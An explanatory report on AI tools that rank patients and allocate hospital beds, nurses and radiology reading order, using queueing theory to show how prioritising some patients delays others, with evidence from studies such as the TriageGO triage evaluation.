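# AI systems that allocate staff attention, beds and nursing time among hospital patients

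## What do these systems decide, and what is scarce?

Hospitals have to divide staff and beds among more patients than they can serve at once, and software now does part of this work. Some programs rank the people in an emergency department waiting room. Others choose a ward for a patient who has to stay, warn that a patient already on a ward is getting worse, or set the number of nurses for a shift. All of these are allocation systems, meaning software that ranks patients or divides staff, beds or appointments among them, whether it advises staff or acts on its own.

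### Beds and nurses

Most emergency patients first meet a triage nurse, who gives each an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent, such as a stopped heart) to 5 (least urgent, such as a prescription renewal). The level largely determines who sees a doctor first and in which part of the department. Undertriage, grading a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, leaves a sick person in the waiting room. Overtriage, grading a patient as more urgent than warranted, does harm that is harder to see, because the patient with the inflated grade does fine while the next patient waits longer.

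Patients too ill to go home need an inpatient bed, either on an ordinary ward or in intensive care, where staff watch the sickest patients continuously. A bed is usable only if it is clean, has a nurse available and suits the patient, who may need an isolation room or a particular specialty. When no ward bed is free, the patient stays in the emergency department, which is called boarding. Emergency nurses then look after boarders as well as new arrivals. The hospital can also put the patient on a ward run by a different specialty, which is called off-service placement.

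Free beds come mostly from discharges. A patient who is well enough to leave at nine in the morning may still be there at four, waiting for a test result or a lift home, and then staff have to clean the bed. Delays in one department also cause delays in others. GE HealthCare's *Leveraging AI to predict hospital chaos before it happens* gives the example of a Monday-morning rush of emergency patients that causes imaging backlogs by noon, late admissions by evening and postponed operations the next day.

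The other limit is the number of nurses. Some places cap the nurse-to-patient ratio, the number of patients each nurse looks after, by law. California allows at most five patients per nurse on a general medical or surgical ward and two in intensive care, so a general ward with twenty beds and three nurses can take only fifteen patients. Hospitals cover gaps with float nurses, who move between units as needed. But a nurse who knows one kind of intensive care unit may not be ready to work safely in another without orientation or supervision, as Varghese (2026) points out in *The CARE Framework*, a review of hospital command centres.

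### Predictors, optimisers and agents

A predictor estimates something, such as the chance that a patient will need intensive care by tomorrow or the number of people likely to be boarding at noon, but it doesn't assign anything. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the US government's count of predictive AI in hospitals, similarly defines predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classify individuals or give them a risk score.

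An optimiser searches for the best assignment, given a list of permitted actions, a set of rules and an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) contains a small worked example of bed management. Beds can be free, dirty or blocked, and some patients need a bed suited to isolation. The program can admit, transfer or discharge patients. Its actions add to a running total, and it looks for the plan with the lowest total. In one problem, two patients are waiting and two beds are free on the same ward, so the best plan is to admit both. With one bed fewer, the program could not admit both, and someone would have to set a numerical penalty for keeping each patient waiting.

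An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act through other software. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) compares how an older tool and an agent would handle a request for clinic contacts. The older tool returns a list, while the agent finds the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free time. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* adds planning and memory of earlier interactions to the definition. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

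The kinds overlap in practice. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a staff-scheduling agent that reads shift preferences, union rules and staffing requirements from a hospital's personnel system. A constraint solver, a type of optimiser, works out the rota, and a language model writes the explanation. The paper, which evaluates its authors' own system, reports 23% fewer manual adjustments than with rotas made by people. Anyone asking why a nurse got three night shifts in a row would need to check the solver's rules, because the language model only supplies the wording.

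### Who has the last word

Programs that work the same way can differ in how much they may do without a person. At the lowest level of authority, a program shows a score and staff decide what to do about it. At the next level, it recommends a ranking or an action, as the emergency triage tool TriageGO does when it suggests an acuity level to the nurse. At the highest level, it acts unless someone stops it. Optimisers and agents can operate at any of these levels. A predictor gains authority when the hospital connects its score to something else, such as a rule that pages a nurse whenever the risk passes a threshold.

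Even at the lower degrees, a score on a screen draws a nurse to one bedside and away from another, and a busy person may accept a recommended ranking without much thought. The last degree differs in that a member of staff has to notice a mistake in time, possibly on behalf of a patient who is not in the building.

Here is where some current products fall. Where the description comes from the maker, it is a vendor's claim.

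- GE HealthCare's *CareIntellect for Operations* is a predictor that also recommends. The company says it forecasts patient-flow problems 72 hours ahead, and the footnotes to its product page rest on an earlier version of the software. According to Pennic (2026), in *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations*, it re-estimates discharge dates every hour and gives prioritised suggestions to charge nurses, who run a unit during a shift. Duke Health in North Carolina and the Queen's Health Systems in Honolulu are the first to implement it.
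- GE's older Command Center software includes a Patient Placement Prioritizer, which HIT Consultant describes as matching patients with available beds at Duke. That is an optimiser's job, whatever the method inside.
- Epic, the largest US maker of electronic health records, has a predictor called Curiosity due in March 2027 and a staff-scheduling module called Teamwork. Its Agent Factory lets hospitals build and run their own agents. Early adopters have it now and wide release should follow in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The degree of authority will depend on what each hospital builds.
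- Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) announced five agents on 16 November. The scheduling agent sorts referrals by clinical urgency, matches each to a slot and can rework existing schedules to fit in urgent patients.
- TeleTracking and LeanTaaS sell tools for bed placement and discharge prediction, and UKG and Qventus sell tools for forecasting staff demand and improving rotas. Varghese lists all four, and they mix prediction with optimisation.
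- Kontakt.io offers an agent for tracking bed availability and moving resources to bottlenecks. Xu and colleagues put it in their lowest evidence tier, for products without a peer-reviewed evaluation.

Scale AI's scheduling agent is the hardest of these systems to classify, because the company does not specify who approves its changes. Reworking a schedule means moving someone who already has an appointment. The company does specify that clinicians review the work of the agents that suggest orders and draft reports. *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that all five agents only prepare work for human review, which goes further than the company's own description. Scale AI gives no outcome figures for the agents. The fall in clinician burnout it cites comes from a study of an AI documentation tool, a different kind of product.

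### What hospitals actually run

Prediction is by far the best-documented use of these systems. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 used predictive AI. Seventy per cent said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks or course of illness, slightly more than said they used predictive AI at all, so the figures are probably accurate to within a few percentage points. Fifty-three per cent reported using AI to help with scheduling, but much of this may also be forecasting, since the questionnaire's examples are predicting missed appointments and the use of reserved blocks of time.

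Chang and colleagues had reported 71% for 2024, but the apparent small decline is probably due to differences in how the two studies measured AI use. Chang and colleagues counted only tools inside the electronic health record and excluded hospitals that answered "don't know". Richwine and colleagues also counted tools outside the record and treated "don't know" as not using AI.

More hospitals now use generative AI (77%) than predictive AI. Generative AI produces text and includes language models, and its main use is writing up consultations from recordings (73%). This may save doctors time, but it does not involve choosing between patients.

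Optimisers are harder to count because the survey had no question about assigning beds or nurses. Varghese gives a rough lower bound of 68 out of 6,093 US hospitals with a fully operational AI command centre, a central office where staff act on live data and forecasts. Some of those centres run on simple rules or older technology. Vendors use looser definitions. GE says its Command Center software supports nearly 500 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *GEHC to collaborate with HI, NC health networks on hospital operations AI*, while Varghese puts the number of hospitals with command centres from any maker at roughly 300 worldwide. Hospitals can run ordinary bed-matching and rota software, such as the scheduling tool Timpani, without a command centre, so the number with some kind of optimiser must be higher than 68.

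Survey estimates of how many organisations use agentic AI differ widely. Pennic (2025), in *KLAS Report*, reports that of more than 3,000 respondents to KLAS Research, a firm that interviews buyers of health software, 17 mentioned agentic AI and one organisation was using it. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare*, based on a survey in the same quarter, found that 19% of respondents' organisations had implemented it and another 51% were trying it out. McKinsey's sample includes insurers and technology firms, and the technology firms were furthest ahead, while KLAS counted people who brought the subject up. The rate for hospitals at the end of 2025 was probably between the two, and closer to the KLAS figure.

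Agents have gone live in the year since, and they mostly do paperwork. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports autonomous agents preparing pharmacy and infusion charts at Advocate, and AI-written chart summaries at all nine ECU hospitals. Case managers use those summaries in daily discharge rounds, which is about as close to a bed decision as any of these examples comes. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), covering a Deloitte survey of 100 leaders, mentions agents for patient check-in and for answering questions about bills and lab results. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has deployed a general-purpose agent for clinical support. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this agent and characterises those in other hospitals as fixed to a single use, such as drafting documents.

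So most of the deployed AI that affects allocation makes predictions. Hospitals also use optimisation, but how much has not been counted. Language-model agents that move patients or nurses exist mainly in vendors' descriptions. Better numbers may follow, because the American Hospital Association (2026) has added a question on "agentic AI" to its yearly survey, with a scheduling agent as the example.

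### One evening, one bed, one nurse

In an invented hospital at seven in the evening, the general ward has one free bed. Dana, the nurse who would take the next patient, already has four, and one of them, Mr Chen, has just set off a deterioration alert, a warning that a ward patient is likely to become critically ill soon. Intensive care is full. Two patients are boarding in the emergency department. Mrs Ortiz, who is 84 and confused from an infection, has been on a trolley for eleven hours. Mr Bell, who is 50 and has pneumonia, has boarded for only two hours, but he needs more oxygen than when he arrived. One float nurse has just started a shift.

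These are rough estimates for the next hour. Dana's three stable patients need 10 minutes each and Mr Chen needs 30, which fills her hour. A new arrival would add 40 minutes of assessment and medicines. Downstairs, the nurse with the two boarders has 110 minutes of work, with 20 for each boarder and 70 for other patients. The float nurse provides 60 more minutes of nursing time wherever she goes.

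| Free bed | Float nurse goes to | Minutes short on the ward | Minutes short in the emergency department | Patients still boarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled | Ward | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Filled | Emergency department | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Held empty | Ward | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Held empty | Emergency department | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Perhaps only Mr Chen would choose the third row. The fourth covers all the nursing work but leaves a bed empty upstairs and two people on trolleys. Filling the bed would get one of them off a trolley but leave someone short of care, either in the emergency department or on the ward where Mr Chen is getting worse. Splitting the float nurse's hour wouldn't prevent this, because with the bed filled there are 190 minutes of work and three nurses have 180 minutes between them.

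Another decision is who gets the bed. Mrs Ortiz has waited far longer, but Mr Bell is more likely to get worse tonight. Whoever doesn't get it is a displaced patient, someone who waits longer, gets less attention or gets a worse place because another patient went first.

A bed tool whose only objective is to minimise total boarding hours would fill the bed. If the next bed suits either Mrs Ortiz or Mr Bell, the tool scores both choices equally, since one of them waits in any case. It also scores the first two rows as equal, because Mr Chen is not boarding and his care is not counted. The deterioration alert has the opposite omission. It draws the float nurse to the ward, but its score leaves out the 30 missing minutes downstairs. If the charge nurse follows the bed tool and sends the float nurse to the emergency department, the result is a burden shift, in which one measure improves by leaving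 other patients or staff worse off. The hospital's boarding figures for that night would be the same whether or not Mr Chen had a nurse beside him.

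## Why does seeing one patient sooner make others wait?

In the invented hospital, giving the last bed to one patient left the other on a trolley. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows that much the same happens on average, over thousands of patients, wherever staff are busy. The theory treats a doctor, a nurse or a scanner as a server that handles one case at a time, while patients arrive at random and need varying amounts of its time. Its main quantity is traffic intensity, the share of staff capacity that arriving work takes up, from 0 (idle) to 1 (saturated). A doctor who gets 4.8 patients an hour and spends ten minutes on each has a traffic intensity of 0.8.

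### The total that no order can change

Suppose the next two patients in line need 5 minutes and 20 minutes of care. The short case waits an extra 20 minutes if the long one goes first, and the long case waits an extra 5 minutes if the short one does. Multiplying each extra wait by the minutes of care the waiting patient needs gives 100 either way. Swapping two neighbours therefore doesn't change the weighted total, and because a series of such swaps can turn any order into any other, every order has the same total. Dijkstra gives this proof in *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982).

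The theorem is the conservation law that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for customers sorted into priority classes. Each class has a load, which is its arrival rate times its average service time, and the loads add up to the traffic intensity. If ρ₁ is the load of class 1 and W₁ its average wait, then

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … = the same number in any order.

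If one class of patients waits less, some other class has to wait more. Virtamo writes in *Priority queues*, a set of university lecture notes, that this holds "no matter how sophisticated the queueing discipline may be". When every class takes equally long to serve on average, changing the order in which patients are seen can't change the average wait over all patients.

The law holds only if staff are never idle while work waits, finish one case before starting the next, and choose the order without regard to how long each case will take. The order also can't affect how many patients arrive or how much care they need, and hospitals probably break this condition most often. A patient who gets sicker in the waiting room may need an hour of care instead of twenty minutes. Seeing that patient early saves work, so everyone behind them may benefit too.

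With several servers, the law is only approximate. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three customers arrive together at two servers. Two of them need one minute each, and the third needs two minutes. The weighted total is 1 if the two-minute customer goes first and 2 if that customer goes last.

### Ten-minute cases

To work out how much longer the others wait, suppose one clinician sees two classes of patients, flagged and unflagged. Flagged patients go first, but the clinician doesn't interrupt a case to see them. Let R be the average time left on the case in progress when a new patient arrives, counting zero if the clinician is free.

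A flagged patient waits for R and then for the flagged patients already in line. The care those patients need adds up to ρ₁W₁ on average, so W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. An unflagged patient waits for R, for everyone already in line, and also for flagged patients who turn up later and go ahead. Solving for the two waits gives

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁) for flagged patients, and

W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) for unflagged patients,

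where ρ is the total traffic intensity. Formulas of this kind go back to *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, a paper from 1954 whose example was urgent messages on a crowded communication channel.

Now suppose that case lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so many cases are short and a few are very long. A case in progress then has another 10 minutes to go on average, however long it has already taken. At a traffic intensity of 0.8 the clinician is busy 80% of the time, so R is 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. The waits are in minutes.

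| Traffic intensity | Share flagged | Flagged patients wait | Unflagged patients wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None (first come, first served) | – | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 9.5 | 47.6 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 13.3 | 66.7 | 40 |
| 0.5 | None (first come, first served) | – | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5.6 | 11.1 | 10 |

When 20% of patients are flagged, each flagged patient waits about 30 minutes less and each unflagged patient waits less than 8 minutes longer, because the added delay is spread across four unflagged patients for every flagged one. A hospital could easily miss this delay if it tracked only flagged patients, whose wait falls by three-quarters, or only the overall average, which doesn't change.

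Both groups wait longer when staff flag half the patients than when they flag a fifth. Each flagged patient has more flagged patients to queue behind, and unflagged patients have more people going ahead of them. If staff flagged everyone, the wait would return to 40 minutes for all patients.

How busy the clinician is matters even more. Dividing one formula by the other shows that unflagged patients wait 1 / (1 − ρ) times as long as flagged ones. That is twice as long at an intensity ρ of 0.5, five times at 0.8 and ten times at 0.9. Above 1, when work arrives faster than staff can do it, the unflagged queue grows without limit, but flagged patients may wait hardly any longer if their own load stays well below 1.

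Software that takes no account of how long cases last can't shorten one group's average wait without lengthening the other's. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) explains that, for two classes and one server, every achievable pair of average waits lies on a single straight line segment, so the software can only choose a point on that segment. In the example with 20% flagged, one end is the pair in the table, 9.5 minutes for flagged patients and 47.6 for unflagged. At the other end, unflagged patients always go first and wait 22.2 minutes on average, while flagged patients wait 111.1. First come, first served is a point in between.

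### Why reorder at all?

Waiting harms some patients more than others. Suppose each minute does five units of harm to a flagged patient and one unit to anyone else. If staff are busy 80% of the time and 20 of 100 patients are flagged, seeing patients in order of arrival causes 7,200 units of harm. Seeing flagged patients first reduces this to about 4,760, although the total waiting time is unchanged. If flags were assigned at random, seeing flagged patients first would still cause 7,200 units on average, so the benefit comes entirely from flagging the patients whom waiting harms more.

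The c-mu rule gives the best order when harm grows steadily with waiting. Staff divide each patient's harm per minute of waiting (c) by the expected minutes of care (1/mu, where mu is the service rate), and serve the patient with the highest result first. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits the idea to Smith, who suggested it for jobs that are all present at the start, and to Cox and Smith, who extended it to jobs that keep arriving.

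The rule sometimes puts the less urgent patient first. Say patient A suffers 3 units of harm per minute of waiting and needs 20 minutes of care, while patient B suffers 1 unit per minute and needs 5 minutes. Their scores are 3/20 = 0.15 and 1/5 = 0.2, so B goes first. A then waits 5 minutes and suffers 15 units of harm. If A went first, B would wait 20 minutes and suffer 20 units. An acuity level covers only urgency, so a queue sorted by acuity alone ignores how long each patient's care takes.

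Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, can often read a normal scan quickly, and an emergency patient may need only that result to move on. The American College of Radiology's *Prioritization of Exams* describes how a radiologist could spend hours on scans that software has marked as positive and neglect these quick ones. A normal result that lets a patient leave the emergency department also frees space there, but a model of the reading queue alone doesn't include that benefit.

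Taking quick cases first lowers the average wait. The conservation law still holds, because it applies to a weighted total of waits in which a long case counts for more than a short one. But patients with long cases wait longer, and in a hospital they may well be the people with the most complicated illnesses.

Harm often grows faster the longer a patient waits. Van Mieghem's generalised rule for this situation raises a patient's score with the time already waited, so that someone with a minor problem eventually overtakes a newcomer with a worse one. He proved the rule close to optimal when the system runs near full capacity. His examples are mostly commercial, such as late orders at a firm, and the proof assumes that each further minute of waiting does at least as much harm as the one before. That seems right for a slowly spreading infection, but it may be wrong for an emergency that does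 most of its damage early, because treatment can then prevent less harm in a patient who has already waited for hours.

Both rules require the harm figures and each patient's class as inputs, but an AI model only predicts the class. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the c-mu rule to predicted classes by correcting for how often the model misclassifies one class as another.

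### Two tools and three kinds of stroke

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 87 AI tools that each look for one urgent condition in a scan and move suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. A hospital may run several at once. Mastrianni, Deshpande and two colleagues, all at the FDA, built a model called multi-QuCAD to estimate how this affects waiting times for everyone on the list (*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, 2025).

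The main test simulates a hospital with one radiologist and three kinds of stroke. Large vessel occlusion is a blocked artery in the brain. Subdural and subarachnoid haemorrhages are bleeds in different layers around the brain. The hospital has one tool for occlusions and another for subdural bleeds, but none for subarachnoid bleeds. Each tool's accuracy is the average for FDA-cleared devices.

Patients with the two covered conditions get their results much sooner, but patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait substantially longer. Mastrianni and colleagues plot these effects as curves, but their inputs also fit the two-class formulas above. With 30 minutes per scan and a traffic intensity of 0.8, the average wait without the tools is 120 minutes for all patients. With the tools, it is just under 40 minutes for patients with an occlusion or a subdural haemorrhage and about 140 minutes for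 those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage.

For the test, the team ranked subarachnoid haemorrhage as more urgent than subdural. So the second tool moves less urgent patients ahead of more urgent ones, because nobody has installed a tool for the more urgent disease. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency doesn't help either, because it only reorders the flagged scans, and most subarachnoid bleeds are never flagged.

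False positives, which are scans a tool flags in patients who don't have the target disease, take up places at the front of the queue. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) calculate the share of all scans flagged by adding true positives and false positives, for an earlier model with one tool. In multi-QuCAD, the occlusion tool catches 92% of occlusions and wrongly flags about 9% of the other scans it checks. Only one in eight of all the scans it checks shows an occlusion, so about two in five flags are false.

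A hospital can make a tool more sensitive, so that it misses fewer patients but raises more false alarms. In a simpler run with only the occlusion tool, this helped occlusion patients until the tool falsely flagged about 20% of the other scans. Above that rate, their advantage shrank because they queued behind false alarms. The delay for patients with subdural bleeds, who had no tool in this run, grew from under 15 minutes to about 50.

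False positives can also help patients the tool wasn't meant for. The subdural tool reads the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeds. When Mastrianni and colleagues made it flag more freely, it caught more subarachnoid bleeds by accident, and eventually these patients gained time too. But the patients the tool was meant for benefited less.

A patient whose disease the tool misses goes to the back of the queue and waits longer than they would have without the tool. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this with arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg university hospital. For a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding on their list, AI ranking cut the average time to a report from 80 minutes to 36 but raised the longest time from 890 minutes to 1,178. They then added a rule that moved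 any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long, which reduced the longest time to 979 minutes and added only 3 minutes to the average.

In the same simulation, the wait for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114. With a perfect classifier it would have risen to 132, because no normal scan would be moved ahead by mistake. Greater accuracy therefore helps sick patients partly by delaying healthy ones more consistently.

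No hospital has confirmed multi-QuCAD's results. Checking them would require every diagnosis on a radiologist's list and the times when each scan arrived and was opened, and the team couldn't get such data. Their simulations mostly agree with their formulas to within 10%, but both rest on the same assumptions, so the agreement only checks the arithmetic. The team deliberately modeled a single radiologist, which shows the effects at their largest. The direction of the result is still hard to doubt because it follows from the conservation law, but the size will differ between hospitals. The model has been in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* since May 2026, for developers and clinicians who want to try their own numbers.

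### Chest scans in Chicago

The earlier one-tool model has been tested in the real world. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans at the University of Chicago from before and after the hospital introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot.

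During working hours the average fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7 (95% confidence interval for the reduction 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by 2.8 minutes, which could easily be chance. The model had predicted reductions of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes. A new scan of some kind reached the radiologists every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the tool saved time mainly when there was a queue to jump.

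This is a before-and-after comparison, and the "after" period, from about December 2019 to April 2022, included most of the pandemic. The researchers also excluded 5,327 scans because staff had entered a completion time later than the time of the report. The result is more convincing than the 22 minutes alone would be, because the contrast between busy and quiet hours matches the theory.

The study did not measure how long unflagged patients waited, and without that measurement a transfer of waiting can look like a saving. The added delay was probably very small here. Scans with clots made up 0.3% of everything these radiologists read, and, judging from the model's inputs, the tool flagged about 0.5%. Spread over all the other scans, the delay comes to well under a minute each. In the stroke model, by comparison, the two tools together flag nearly a quarter of the list. One tool for a rare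 disease delays other patients very little, but each further tool enlarges the group that goes first. A hospital that evaluates the tools one at a time could find each one harmless and miss their combined delay.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that a fourth radiologist in working hours would have cut the tool's benefit to almost nothing, while one fewer in off-hours could have raised it to nearly an hour, even with scans arriving slightly less often. They suggest that such differences explain why other hospitals' results for lung clots conflict, ranging from a significant saving of 12 minutes to no significant saving. A large benefit from a triage tool is therefore also a sign that the department is short of staff. The fourth radiologist would also have shortened the wait for unflagged patients.

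A review of 38 studies, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found that tools that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for tools that only displayed a notification. Most of the speed seems to come from moving some patients ahead of others.

### When nobody has to lose

Reducing the load on staff, or helping them share it better, can leave both groups better off. The table uses the earlier example of a clinician at an intensity of 0.8, whose patients all waited 40 minutes under first come, first served. In each row, 20% of patients are flagged, and every row except the first includes one other change.

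| Change | Flagged patients wait | Unflagged patients wait |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging only | 9.5 | 47.6 |
| 10% fewer cases arrive | 8.4 | 30.0 |
| Cases take 9 minutes on average, not 10 | 7.6 | 27.0 |
| Two equally busy clinicians share one queue | 4.2 | 21.2 |
| A second clinician joins the first | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The last row shows spare capacity, which is the most effective option and usually the most expensive. It lowers traffic intensity to 0.4, where patients wait so little that the order in which they are seen hardly matters.

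Pooling two queues costs less because it uses staff the hospital already has. It keeps one clinician from sitting idle while the other has a line. But the staff must be able to do each other's work, and nurses from different intensive care units often can't. Pooling can also lengthen waits on the quieter side. If a clinician at an intensity of 0.4 pools with one at 0.9, waits on the busy side fall from 90 minutes to 7.3, while waits on the quiet side rise from 6.7 minutes to 7.3.

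AI may help most by reducing the time each case takes. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order. At least four weeks later, they read them again with AI ranking the X-rays and helping to draft the reports. The median time to read and report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute. Turnaround fell by around 90% in every urgency group. Reordering alone could not have shortened turnaround for the normal X-rays, because it put them at the back of the list.

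Those figures are surely better than ordinary practice would produce. The radiologists had seen the X-rays before and had to use the drafting tool, and times were measured from the start of a reading session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. The study also can't separate the effect of drafting from the effect of ranking. Still, the table suggests that a far smaller gain would be enough, since cutting the time per case by 10% more than makes up for the extra wait for unflagged patients.

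Cutting unnecessary cases works similarly. Sridharan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI reduced radiologists' workload by screening out normal chest X-rays. The saving is real only if the people screened out didn't need a radiologist. A patient whose illness the AI misses is removed from the queue rather than placed at the back of it.

Hospitals can also use up the gain by sending clinicians more patients. If cases take 9 minutes and the clinician gets 11% more patients, traffic intensity is back at 0.8. More people get care, which may be well worth it, but unflagged patients wait 43 minutes, longer than before the hospital installed the system.

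## Does AI triage help, and whom does it slow down?

Prioritizing patients helps only if the right ones go first, and triage nurses often misjudge which those are. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments*, which covers more than 5 million visits, concludes that mistakes are common with the five-level scale that most US triage nurses use. Undertriage was more likely for patients who had recently been in intensive care. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* puts overtriage at almost 30% of patients, and explains that it slows care for sicker people by filling the main treatment area with patients who don't need to be there.

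### How TriageGO grades a patient

TriageGO recommends an acuity level to the triage nurse. It uses the patient's age, sex, main complaint and means of arrival, such as on foot or by ambulance. It also uses the heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and blood pressure that the nurse measures, and the active medical problems in the patient's record. It doesn't use race.

From these data it estimates the probability of three outcomes, which Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define as follows:

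- Critical care means admission to intensive care or death in the hospital.
- Emergency surgery means an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next.
- Hospital admission means any inpatient stay.

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions about the data, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Every hospital has its own version.

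The software then compares these probabilities with thresholds to recommend a level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. With made-up thresholds, a patient with a 12% risk of critical care might get level 2, while one with a 1% risk and a 5% chance of admission might get level 5. Setting the thresholds involves the same trade-off between missed patients and false alarms as it does for the stroke tools.

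The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, along with a plain-language explanation based on how much each input raised or lowered the estimate (its Shapley value). The nurse can then accept the level or choose another.

The choice of outcomes affects who waits. For the lower levels, admission is a proxy for how much a patient needs prompt care. Someone with a dislocated shoulder may be in terrible pain but will almost certainly go home the same day, so the software would tend to grade them low, leaving it to the nurse to object.

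### Three emergency departments, before and after

The main study of TriageGO, by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in *NEJM AI*, covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one health system in the northeastern US. The departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each adoption with the 180 days after.

Nurses using the tool gave a high acuity level to more of the patients who later went to intensive care or died in the hospital, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. Patients reached a care area sooner, and critically ill patients saved the most time, moving to critical care more than two hours earlier. An advertisement for a webinar by the researchers, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, reports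 a 33% drop in time to initial care, which may be only a few minutes if the wait was already short.

Nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have been better nurses, who knew when the recommendation was right.

The results on race are encouraging but harder to check. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) studied racial differences in a multisite rollout in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*. AI CERTs, a secondary source, reports that detection of high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients, which narrowed the gap between them. A model without race as an input can still treat groups differently. Teeple investigated one way this can happen, using a model patterned on a deployed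 triage tool. If one group's medical records list fewer of their existing problems, the model has less information when it grades those patients.

### Who moved down

Levin and colleagues give the number of visits at levels 3 to 5, and the number at levels 1 and 2 follows by subtraction.

| Acuity level | Visits before | Visits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) | −48 |
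| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) | −4,478 |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) | +12,366 |
| All | 83,404 | 91,244 | +7,840 |

The number of high-acuity patients hardly changed, so the better detection came from choosing different people for those levels. More older patients and people short of breath received high-acuity ratings, and more younger patients and people with chest pain received low ones.

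Low-acuity visits rose by more than the total did, which suggests that nurses graded some patients lower than they would have before. About 4,500 patients were graded lower if every extra visit was for a minor problem, and about 10,500 if the extra patients were as sick as the earlier ones.

Moving to a less urgent level may have been good for many of them. In these departments, patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, an area for quick treatment where they may not need a bed. Patients at level 3 typically wait longest. So a less urgent level can mean a shorter wait. The queueing models in the previous section don't allow for this because they have only one line.

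The patients most likely to have been slowed down are those who would have been assigned level 4 or 5 even without AI triage. They now share the fast track with many others, because low-acuity visits rose by 62%. Unless the hospitals moved staff there, waits on the fast track may well have grown. Levin and colleagues report a single median stay for all patients, so we can't tell from it whether this group waited longer.

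If the nurse wrongly sends a sick patient to the fast track, staff there may miss the illness because they expect minor complaints. For example, a few young people with chest pain are having a heart attack, though most are not. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study can't show how many of those who moved down became seriously ill at home. The webinar advertisement nevertheless promises "safe reclassification" of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients. That number is the fall in level 3's share of visits and doesn't measure safety.

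Fast tracks can also treat groups unequally. In *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system*, Black patients with high-acuity conditions were 40% more likely than others to end up on the fast track. If the figures for TriageGO hold up, better detection of severe illness in Black patients would help reduce this disparity. But a hospital that expands its fast track should still check for such disparities among the patients sent there.

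### More patients for the same staff

The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Completed visits rose by 9.6%, without extra staff or space.

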